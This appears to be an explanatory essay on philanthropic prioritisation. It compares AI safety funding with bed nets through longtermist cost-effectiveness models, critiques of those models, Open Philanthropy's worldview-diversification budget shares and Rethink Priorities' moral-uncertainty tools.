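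The argument also depends on moral premises. Future lives have to count as much as present ones, because even a modest annual discount makes people a few centuries away count for almost nothing. It also has to be bad for happy people never to exist, which some philosophers deny. On their view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is a special case, because people could still exist after an AI catastrophe. An AI system, or a dictator who controls one, might rule a large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Work on AI could make that population better off, which most theories count as a benefit.

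The figures also depend on when they were calculated. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and when they wrote, Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk. The field has grown a great deal since. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, and that much larger investments in longtermist priorities need further argument.

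This comparison may undervalue bed nets. The 0.025 figure leaves out everything that happens after the next century, although a child who survives may have descendants who live beyond it. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden conclude that work on extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

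Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, and it gives no special weight to the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. These estimates imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

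They propose a package that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, pathogen detection, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Up to $10 billion of the money would go to AI.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 (5 billion deaths among 9 billion people) | 0.055 points |
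| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the paper uses the least favourable official values. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. The 0.1 points are again an assumption, which the paper calls "a low bar", and its best guess is 0.5.

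In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

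These results don't show that AI safety is a better use of a donor's money than bed nets. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), objected that $10 million per life is about 2,000 times what it costs a GiveWell charity to save one. The same problem affects Shulman and Thornley's package. If it has a 0.1% chance of preventing at least 5 billion deaths, it saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the chance is 0.5%, the figure they prefer. Those costs are low by the US Department of Transportation's standards but high for a donor who could fund nets, though individual measures in the package may be far cheaper than the average.

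Shulman and Thornley also say that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to spend far more than cost-benefit analysis justifies. It might pay researchers to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents would live cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy, and that democratic governments therefore shouldn't adopt it. They also think that spending only as much as cost-benefit analysis justifies would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

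What they call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, fall beyond that limit because they do little for people alive now. They want governments to fund these goods only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. Private foundations don't need voters' consent, so the limit applies less directly to them, but they still have to decide whether the larger, long-run argument is sound.

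### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad tests that argument in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value reasoning and the moral importance of future people, and disputes only how large a future a donor can hope to save.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r* that humanity dies out in it. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of a geometric series:

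*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

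The risk *r* cancels out because a higher *r* means more danger to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save. Even a donor who eliminated all of this century's risk would add only the value of one more century. This is awkward for people who think that extinction is both likely and overwhelmingly important to prevent. If the donor instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because each point is worth one hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%.

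The model also shows how optimistic Greaves and MacAskill's numbers are. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives is 10,000 centuries of 10 billion lives each. In Thorstad's model, the future is worth that much only if the risk is about 0.01% per century.

Reducing extinction risk can still cost less per life saved than bed nets, however. If the risk is a pessimistic 20% per century, each century has 10 billion lives, and $1 billion lowers the risk by a cautious 0.001 percentage points, the gain is 0.00001 × 10 billion ÷ 0.2, or 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is less than the $5,000 for bed nets, but the margin is now small enough that the result depends on the assumed risk reduction, as it does when only present people count. Thorstad himself says that reducing existential risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so."

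He tries several changes that might restore the astronomical value. Later centuries could be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century and 500*v* when it is 0.02%. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v* and about 5 million *v* respectively. Growth therefore raises the value of the cut far more for the optimist than for the pessimist. A donor might also reduce the risk in every future century, for instance by founding an institution that lasts. At 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century's value.

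### A time of perils

Cutting risk can be worth much more if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, because surviving the next few centuries then opens up a very long future. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows how many centuries a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

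| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk has a large value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the period is longer, humanity will probably not reach safety even if it survives this century, so there is less to gain from helping it survive the century.

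Is such a period likely? People who worry about extinction usually blame powerful new technology, which will presumably become more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and looks at what particular virtues could do. For example, if all nations became fully united, each would care about everyone's safety, not just its own. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply their concern by at most twenty, and the hypothesis requires a far larger change.

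Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it fits the main dangers. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, which is roughly right for climate change, but risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. Safety research can itself add to the danger. A method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth, for instance, could also direct one towards it. The model's main result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to let others pay.

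Advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it would take too long to assess in the same paper, but it is probably the most important version of the hypothesis for donors to AI safety. It would make the arrival of such a system the main danger to get through. It is also close to the scenario that Greaves and MacAskill fear, in which an AI or a dictator keeps power forever. Whether the long future is safe or lost would depend on the authority's aims.

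Defenders of the larger numbers can make their case even if a time of perils is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If a donor gives only a 1% chance to the most favourable entry in the table, a two-century period of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%, that chance alone adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the 10% cut, sixteen times the value under the constant-risk model. A lower final risk would add more. This is a good reply if expected value is the right guide, but it makes the case depend on a possibility that the donor considers improbable.

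### Effects that fade

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, a donor's influence may not last. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) builds two models on the idea that it is harder to make a predictable difference to the more distant future. One good reason to accept this idea is that societies may behave chaotically, so that small errors in our knowledge of the present ruin any long-range forecast. Another is that, as Tarsney observes, it is hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead.

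The crucial quantity is the annual chance that later events cancel an action's effect. If that chance is 1%, the effect lasts a hundred years on average and has only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. If it is one in a million, the effect lasts a million years on average.

Nobody knows the true annual rate, and the lowest plausible rates have the most influence on an expected-value calculation. A donor who is 99.9% sure that the rate is 1%, and sees a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million, should expect the effect to last about 1,100 years. About 1,000 of those years come from the 0.1% chance of the lower rate.

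Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if donors simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, he finds that the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that some effects don't fade. Extinction is permanent, since humanity will not evolve a second time, and control of civilisation by an AI that can copy itself indefinitely might be nearly permanent. An action that changes which of these states the world enters has a lasting effect, even if everything else about the far future is unpredictable. The reply is strongest for preventing extinction. But a world that avoids extinction this century can still suffer it in the next, so the argument returns to Thorstad's question about later risk.

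### Cluelessness

Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can tell whether an action will make the far future better or worse. In its simplest form, this worry applies to everything people do. A trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, with effects over the centuries that matter far more than the shopping. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but think that such effects cancel out in expected value, because the shopper has no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

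AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect. Insisting that it is no more likely to succeed than to do harm has been called "overly pessimistic". But harm is a serious possibility. NunoSempere recalls that the rationality community, an online movement that took AI risk seriously early on, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By warning that AI would be powerful, its members may have encouraged others to build it. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* thinks it is unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, has done more good than harm.

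Doubt about whether spending will lower or raise the risk can matter as much as doubt about the size of the effect, and donors can include it in the calculation. Suppose that $1 billion will either lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If the chance of lowering it is 75%, the expected benefit halves and the expected cost of saving one person alive today rises from $1,250 to $2,500. At 51%, only a fiftieth of the benefit remains and the cost is $62,500.

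Considerations that nobody has thought of are harder to allow for. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. That person would not have known how much good science would do, and might have paid for the violent spread of Christianity instead. Modern donors may be missing something just as important. They answer that a donor can only act on the information available, and can include "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" as one more outcome. Greaves and MacAskill add that donors who feel too ignorant to act can pay for research, or invest the money until someone knows more.

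Other critics argue that, with so little evidence, a donor should consider a range of probabilities instead of settling on one. On this view, if AI safety beats bed nets at some probabilities in the range and loses at others, neither is better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes probabilities low enough for bed nets to win, but they are less sure of this than of their claim that settling on such a low probability would be unreasonable. They list this kind of uncertainty, known as cluelessness, among the weakest points of their case, along with the cost-effectiveness numbers and the problem of tiny probabilities.

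### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate that last problem with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is large enough. Many people who accept expected value in ordinary decisions reject it in cases like this.

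Refusing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous prizes also leads to problems. In an argument that Greaves and MacAskill report, Beckstead and Thomas start with a certain benefit and then offer a sequence of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the last and a much larger prize. Taking every step seems sensible, but the sequence ends in a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who prefers the original certainty to the final gamble must refuse at least one step, where no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for an arbitrarily small drop in probability. This also seems unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards distrusting intuitions about very small probabilities, though they regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

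They also question whether the probabilities are small enough to be a problem. By their estimate, $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People routinely guard against smaller risks, for example by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, where the chance of dying is about one in a million. At the same rate, the roughly $600 million that the movement gave to reduce catastrophic risks in 2025 would have about a one-in-170,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for individual donors, since a $10,000 gift would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance.

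Donors who count only people alive today still have to decide whether to accept long odds. Spent on bed nets at $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. The same amount spent on AI safety would save as many people on average if it had a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving 8 billion lives, but otherwise it would save nobody.

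## Open Philanthropy's division of its budget between worldviews

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, began as a critic of work on AI risk. In May 2012 he published a long review of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small group raising money to help make future AI safe, and advised against giving to it. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. A tool, such as a route planner, works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent acts on its own. He also rejected the idea that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation.

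By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had held back because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about the danger. He had guessed that AI researchers had strong reasons for their lack of concern and weren't bothering to argue. Then he got to know some of them, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he no longer found the researchers' silence reassuring.

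He had also distrusted projects that couldn't learn by trial and error. Reading the history of philanthropy persuaded him that people had achieved remarkable things mainly through reasoning, and often enough to be worth imitating. He says these changes were a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a focus in 2015–16, though he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

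Having changed his mind on such a large question, Karnofsky had reason to expect that he would do so again. Later in 2016, he set out a policy for funders who might change their minds again.

### The case for spreading the money

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern morality, facts or method, and are often hard to separate. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

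He starts with the case against dividing the budget. At the time, GiveWell estimated that bed nets could save a year of life for about $100, while Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages improved hens' lives at a cost equivalent to one cent per hen-year. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter, they do no good. The two causes would be about equal only if the true weight fell in a narrow range. On this argument, one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder that cares only about expected value should fund only its best guess. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a foundation that achieves nothing doesn't suffer anything comparable to bankruptcy.

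Karnofsky first replied that returns diminish. For a cause such as AI risk, he thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, and that beyond that, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among ten worldviews, and $10 million does 5 units of good under one of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10.

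On these numbers, putting the whole budget into the best worldview beats an even spread only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Estimates for AI safety often exceed that. Even with Greaves and MacAskill's restricted count of future lives, AI safety saves an estimated 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, so to justify dividing the budget he also needs a reason not to take such multiples at face value.

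Karnofsky's reason is that he doubts the method of comparison as well as the numbers that go into it. Some people would bet on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the payoff would be so large if they were right. He thinks people who reason this way have left themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds. For each worldview, he sees intelligent people who know the arguments and still reject it, and he thinks any of the leading worldviews might look best after more thought. Once he allows for doubts about expected-value models themselves, he tends to think of the main worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He finds this hard to model formally, and a donor who trusts the large multiples has little reason to agree.

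He also makes an argument from fairness, which doesn't assume that any one worldview is correct. In it, ten people with different values agree to share their money before they know which of them will be rich. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares them to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings. On Karnofsky's figures, a winner who keeps everything does 2 units of good by their own standards, and the other nine get nothing. If the winner shares equally, each of the ten gets 1 unit by their own standards. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning can therefore expect 0.2 units without the agreement and 1 unit with it. However, the agreement is hypothetical, and a donor who is sure of their own values may not feel bound by it.

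Working on several causes also keeps a funder's options open. Hiring staff, finding grantees and learning a field take years, so a funder can expand a cause much faster if it already works on it. Berger, for example, spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and was initially sceptical that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. By 2026 he saw continued fast progress in AI as the default. Because the AI team already existed, it could more than triple its technical safety grants in 2025.

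A broad funder is also useful to more donors. In the two years before Open Philanthropy changed its name, outside donors gave more than $300 million with its help, mostly to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. A funder that worked only on AI would have had little to offer these donors, most of whom, Tuna said, were not part of the effective altruism community.

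The remaining benefits are practical. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another, journalists can more easily see what motivates the funder, and a varied workplace helps with morale and recruiting. The funder's record also becomes easier to judge. A foundation learns little about its judgement from one failed long shot. But if it makes ten independent bets, each with a 20% chance of success, it has an 89% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would suggest that it is choosing badly. Karnofsky concedes that real bets share some reasoning, which limits this benefit.

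He doesn't recommend diversification to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Small gifts hardly change the returns in a cause, and small donors don't have teams to keep in reserve.

### The 2018 shares

Karnofsky's essay left open how much money each worldview should get. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published a tentative answer, based on three worldviews. Under the longtermist worldview, a grant's value depends on its effect on civilisation's long-run prospects. Under the other two, it depends on benefits over roughly the next 50 years, and they differ over whether animals count. Open Philanthropy would give each worldview its own "bucket" of money and spend it by that worldview's standards.

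Open Philanthropy's main objection in the update to scoring every grant in one unit is that the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose a donor sees a 10% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken's expected value is 0.1% of a person's, which is enough for cheap chicken campaigns to beat grants that help people. If the same donor measures in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and grants that help people rank higher. Open Philanthropy thought a similar problem arises when a donor weighs adding happy lives in the future against improving the lives of people who will exist anyway.

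Karnofsky, who wrote the update, also appealed to an intuition about rare opportunities. In a hypothetical case, the usual grants for people improve one year of life for $500, while the donor estimates that chicken campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. A chance then comes up to improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, which is 1,000 times better per dollar than the usual human-focused grant but less than half as good as the chicken campaigns. A donor using a single ranking would reject it, but Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

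The update expected to recommend the following allocations.

| Purpose | Expected allocation |
|---|---|
| Long-term future, mainly by reducing global catastrophic risks | At least 50% of all available capital |
| "Straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year |
| Farm animal welfare | Substantial, with no cut to the existing commitment |

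The rows overlap, since research on pandemic pathogens, for instance, can count as both science and catastrophic-risk work. Open Philanthropy left the rest undecided.

The longtermist share depended on the stakes and the available opportunities as well as on how convinced the staff were. Karnofsky's intuitions still leaned against giving great weight to future lives that might never exist. But he saw a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives implies. He also thought the opportunities were unusually good and that other philanthropists were largely neglecting them. Open Philanthropy planned to give more to a worldview with more at stake, though not as much more as an expected-value calculation would require.

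Karnofsky justified the 10% for straightforward charity differently, saying he would be uncomfortable giving nothing, or a trivial amount, to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save money for speculative projects. He admitted he had no satisfying explanation for this intuition, but the other board members, including Tuna and Moskovitz, shared it. He thought a share under 1% was clearly too small, and one over 50% clearly too large if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. Open Philanthropy tied half of the 10% to each year's total giving and let GiveWell choose when to spend the rest. This led to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. The same method led to $64 million for 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*.

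The most lasting change was probably that Open Philanthropy stopped judging all grants against a single benchmark. Staff would now compare a longtermist grant only with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the longtermist bucket. In early 2023, for example, after FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy raised the bar for its longtermist grants. Only about 40% of its recent longtermist grantmaking, by value, would have passed the new bar without further conditions.

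Open Philanthropy also planned a "worldview investigations" team to examine the debatable views behind its choice of causes and invite outside criticism of them. The shares were always provisional. In 2025, about half of Coefficient Giving's spending went to catastrophic risks, in line with the 2018 minimum.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between AI safety and global health, and in each cause it takes four times as much money to do twice as much good. Good then rises with the square root of spending. If AI safety does *k* times as much good as global health with the same sum, the total is

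*k*√*a* + √*h*, where *a* + *h* = 100.

*a* and *h* are the amounts spent on AI safety and global health, in millions of dollars. The total is highest when the next dollar does equal good in both causes, which happens when *a*/*h* = *k*². The table compares that split with a fixed $50 million for each cause.

| AI safety's advantage (*k*) | Best split (AI safety / global health) | Good at best split | Good at even split | Loss from even split |
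|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million / $50 million | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0% |
| 3 | $90 million / $10 million | 31.6 | 28.3 | 11% |
| 10 | $99 million / $1 million | 100.5 | 77.8 | 23% |
| 100 | $99.99 million / $10,000 | 1,000 | 714 | 29% |

Diminishing returns keep a large share of the budget in global health only when the two causes have fairly similar estimated value. But an even split never does more than about 29% less good than the best split, however large the advantage of AI grants. If the AI grants turned out to be worthless, the even split would do seven times as much good as the $99 million / $1 million split. A careful expected-value calculation would already have included that possibility in the tenfold advantage, so fixed buckets appeal mainly to a funder that doesn't trust the calculation.

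A donor with fixed buckets also gives up some gains that don't depend on comparing the causes. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, opportunities in AI safety become three times as good as usual. In the other, opportunities in global health do, perhaps because governments have cut aid. Before knowing which future will occur, the people managing the two buckets could agree that the one with the better opportunities will get $90 million.

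| | AI safety | Global health | Good done by AI safety, in its own units | Good done by global health, in its own units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buckets, AI opportunities better | $50 million | $50 million | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Fixed buckets, health opportunities better | $50 million | $50 million | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Deal, AI opportunities better | $90 million | $10 million | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| Deal, health opportunities better | $10 million | $90 million | 3.2 | 28.5 |

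With fixed buckets, the expected good is 14.1 units for each cause. The deal raises this to 15.8 units, a gain of 12%. Nobody has to decide how many units of one cause's good are worth a unit of the other's.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update suggested a deal of this kind. The longtermist buckets would get extra money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse in the next 100 years seemed to rise above some level, and the near-term buckets would get extra if it seemed to fall below another. The update also proposed honouring deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew about the main risks. This is harder to do well. By 2018 the staff already thought AI was a large risk, so they would have had to guess what terms a less informed version of themselves would have accepted, and it would have been easy to imagine terms that suited their present views. Open Philanthropy said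 its ideas here were "quite unsettled". (Rethink Priorities has since built tools that model bargaining between moral outlooks.)

### Objections

Critics can fairly call the shares arbitrary. Karnofsky himself called an equal split, the simplest rule, "blunt and unprincipled", and even that split depends on how a funder counts worldviews. The 2018 update first listed four, because longtermists and near-termists can each give moral weight to animals or not. Four equal buckets would give longtermism half the money. But the update described the two longtermist worldviews as almost the same, since both favour similar grants, and merging them would cut longtermism's share to a third.

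He suggested instead that staff write down their own weights, perhaps in a shared spreadsheet like GiveWell's, and discuss where they differed. This would make their judgements visible but wouldn't remove the need for them. A funder that insists on one unit also has to make such judgements, as the chicken example shows.

Buckets can also produce inconsistent decisions when beliefs change. If staff become much more worried about AI but leave the shares alone, the foundation's spending doesn't reflect what they have learned. But adjusting the shares at every change of mind would take money from malaria programmes for reasons unrelated to malaria. Open Philanthropy chose to revisit the shares periodically and phase in large changes over several years. It accepted that budgets would sometimes lag behind its beliefs, because specialist staff need stable budgets to plan and grantees rely on continued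 support.

A more fundamental objection is that without a common unit, nobody can say whether a dollar would do more good in another bucket. Open Philanthropy replies that for some moral disagreements no such unit may exist, and a funder that invents one only hides the problem. This is reasonable where the worldviews value different things. It is weaker for AI safety and global health, because both can save people alive today, so even the near-term bucket might pay for AI safety.

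Open Philanthropy acknowledges in the update that some catastrophic-risk work might qualify on near-term grounds alone, and it defines straightforward charity to exclude "highly exotic or speculative claims". In effect, the money set aside for GiveWell depends on a rule about what kind of evidence to accept, which a donor could endorse whatever they think about future generations.

### Practice now, and the donors' own preferences

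Coefficient Giving still uses a mixture of methods. In his letter of March 2026, Berger describes its traditional approach as equalising marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". The aim is to move money between funds until an extra dollar would do about the same good in any of them. But he says the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Returns are easiest to equalise where programmes measure good in the same unit, as the Global Health and Wellbeing teams do. Someone still has to decide how much weight each worldview deserves when dividing money between bed nets and AI safety.

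These decisions are easier when the total budget is growing. Nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, and Berger wants staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs and more on building things to fund. He says many of the best grants were far above the funding bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation. A funder that only compared the applications it received would have missed them.

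The 2018 update said that staff judgements would inform the decision but that the funders of Good Ventures would "make the final call". Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Tuna and Moskovitz rely on Coefficient Giving for research and recommendations. They don't have to accept the recommendations, and in 2024 they drew back from some areas that Open Philanthropy had recommended.

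Good Ventures said that working on so many causes and strategies had "stretched us too thin". It wanted to concentrate on fewer, which its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" to. It said the decision was its own, not one made by Open Philanthropy's staff. The areas it left accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, but it also stopped expanding into new causes by default. The work it ruled out included research on whether AI systems could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

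In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky had mostly described the benefits of funding many causes, and the main limit he saw was how many staff each cause needed. Good Ventures ran into a different limit. Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and he objected when others reduced the decision to public relations. A cause could now look excellent under a plausible worldview and still get no money, because the donors lacked the conviction to defend it. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost", though he also thinks philanthropy is the natural way to fund causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support.

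Good Ventures withdrew from only some areas and planned to keep increasing its giving in the others. By October 2025 it was again open to recommendations on the moral status of AI systems. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy's staff had to meet a higher bar for any grant that would take up the couple's limited attention, and they put more effort into finding other donors. Catastrophic-risk work needed those donors most because it depended most heavily on Good Ventures.

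## Rethink Priorities' tools for splitting money under moral uncertainty

Open Philanthropy's leaders set the share for each worldview largely by judgement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on global health, animals and AI, has tried to calculate such shares instead. Users state how much weight they give to animals and the far future and how much risk they accept, and a model calculates the split. Since May 2026 the organisation has also run a fund that divides donations this way.

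Rethink Priorities' *AMA* describes the three projects that produced the tools. One compared the welfare of different species, so that a donor could weigh helping a hen against helping a person. Another looked at what donors should do if they don't simply maximise expected value. The third produced software for building a portfolio of causes, including a "moral parliament".

### Simulating the value of a grant

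Rethink Priorities (2023) built its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The organisation wanted to test the claim that anyone who maximises expected value must put existential risk ahead of everything else.

The model uses Monte Carlo simulation. The user gives a range for each uncertain input instead of a single best guess. The model draws a random value from each range, calculates how much good the project would do, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution shows the average benefit and how often the project achieves nothing or does harm.

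The 2026 version, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains, starts from the following inputs.

| Cause | Unit of benefit | Further inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Years of life saved, years of disability averted, doublings of one person's income for a year | The value of each benefit relative to the others |
| Animal welfare | Years of suffering averted, by species | The chance that the species matters morally, and how much it matters if so |
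| Catastrophic risks | Years of life saved, including those of people born later | The size of each risk, how far a grant reduces it, and how much later effects count |

In the 2023 results, the best animal welfare projects had a much higher expected value than the leading global health projects, though the animal welfare estimates were somewhat more uncertain. Rethink Priorities also found that much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects.

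For example, suppose a project's benefit is the product of three inputs, each of which is usually 1 but has a 10% chance of being 10. In 73% of simulations the benefit is 1, yet the average is about 6.9. More than half of that average comes from the 2.8% of simulations in which at least two inputs are 10. A donor who funds the project for its average benefit is mostly paying for results that will probably not occur.

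The problem is worse for existential risk, where a few deeply uncertain inputs mostly determine the long-run value. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' model was not surprised that the result would depend mostly on how long the future lasts and how fast humanity expands.

How much weight a donor gives the far future can reverse the ranking. Suppose an AI safety grant does 10 units of good in the next century and 100,000 units after 500 years, while a hen welfare grant does 50 units within 20 years. If effects after 500 years count for nothing, the hen grant does more good, 50 units to 10. If they count for 1% of their value, the AI grant does more, 1,010 units to 50. The two grants are equal at a weight of only 0.04%.

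Rethink Priorities called the 2023 model inadequate for definitive comparisons. The model was more useful for identifying which assumptions a ranking depends on, including the donor's attitude to risk.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Suppose a donor has $1 billion and can save 200,000 people for certain with bed nets. The alternative is a programme of AI safety grants with a 0.0125% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a 0.0025% chance of causing one. The expected benefit of the grants is 1 million lives saved minus 200,000 lost, or 800,000. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were 0.01% instead, the expected benefit would be 200,000 lives, the same as for bed nets.

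A donor who is averse to the worst outcomes might count each death in a global catastrophe as two ordinary deaths, which raises the value of the AI programme to 1.6 million. This aversion favours AI safety and pandemic preparedness as long as the work makes catastrophe less likely on balance.

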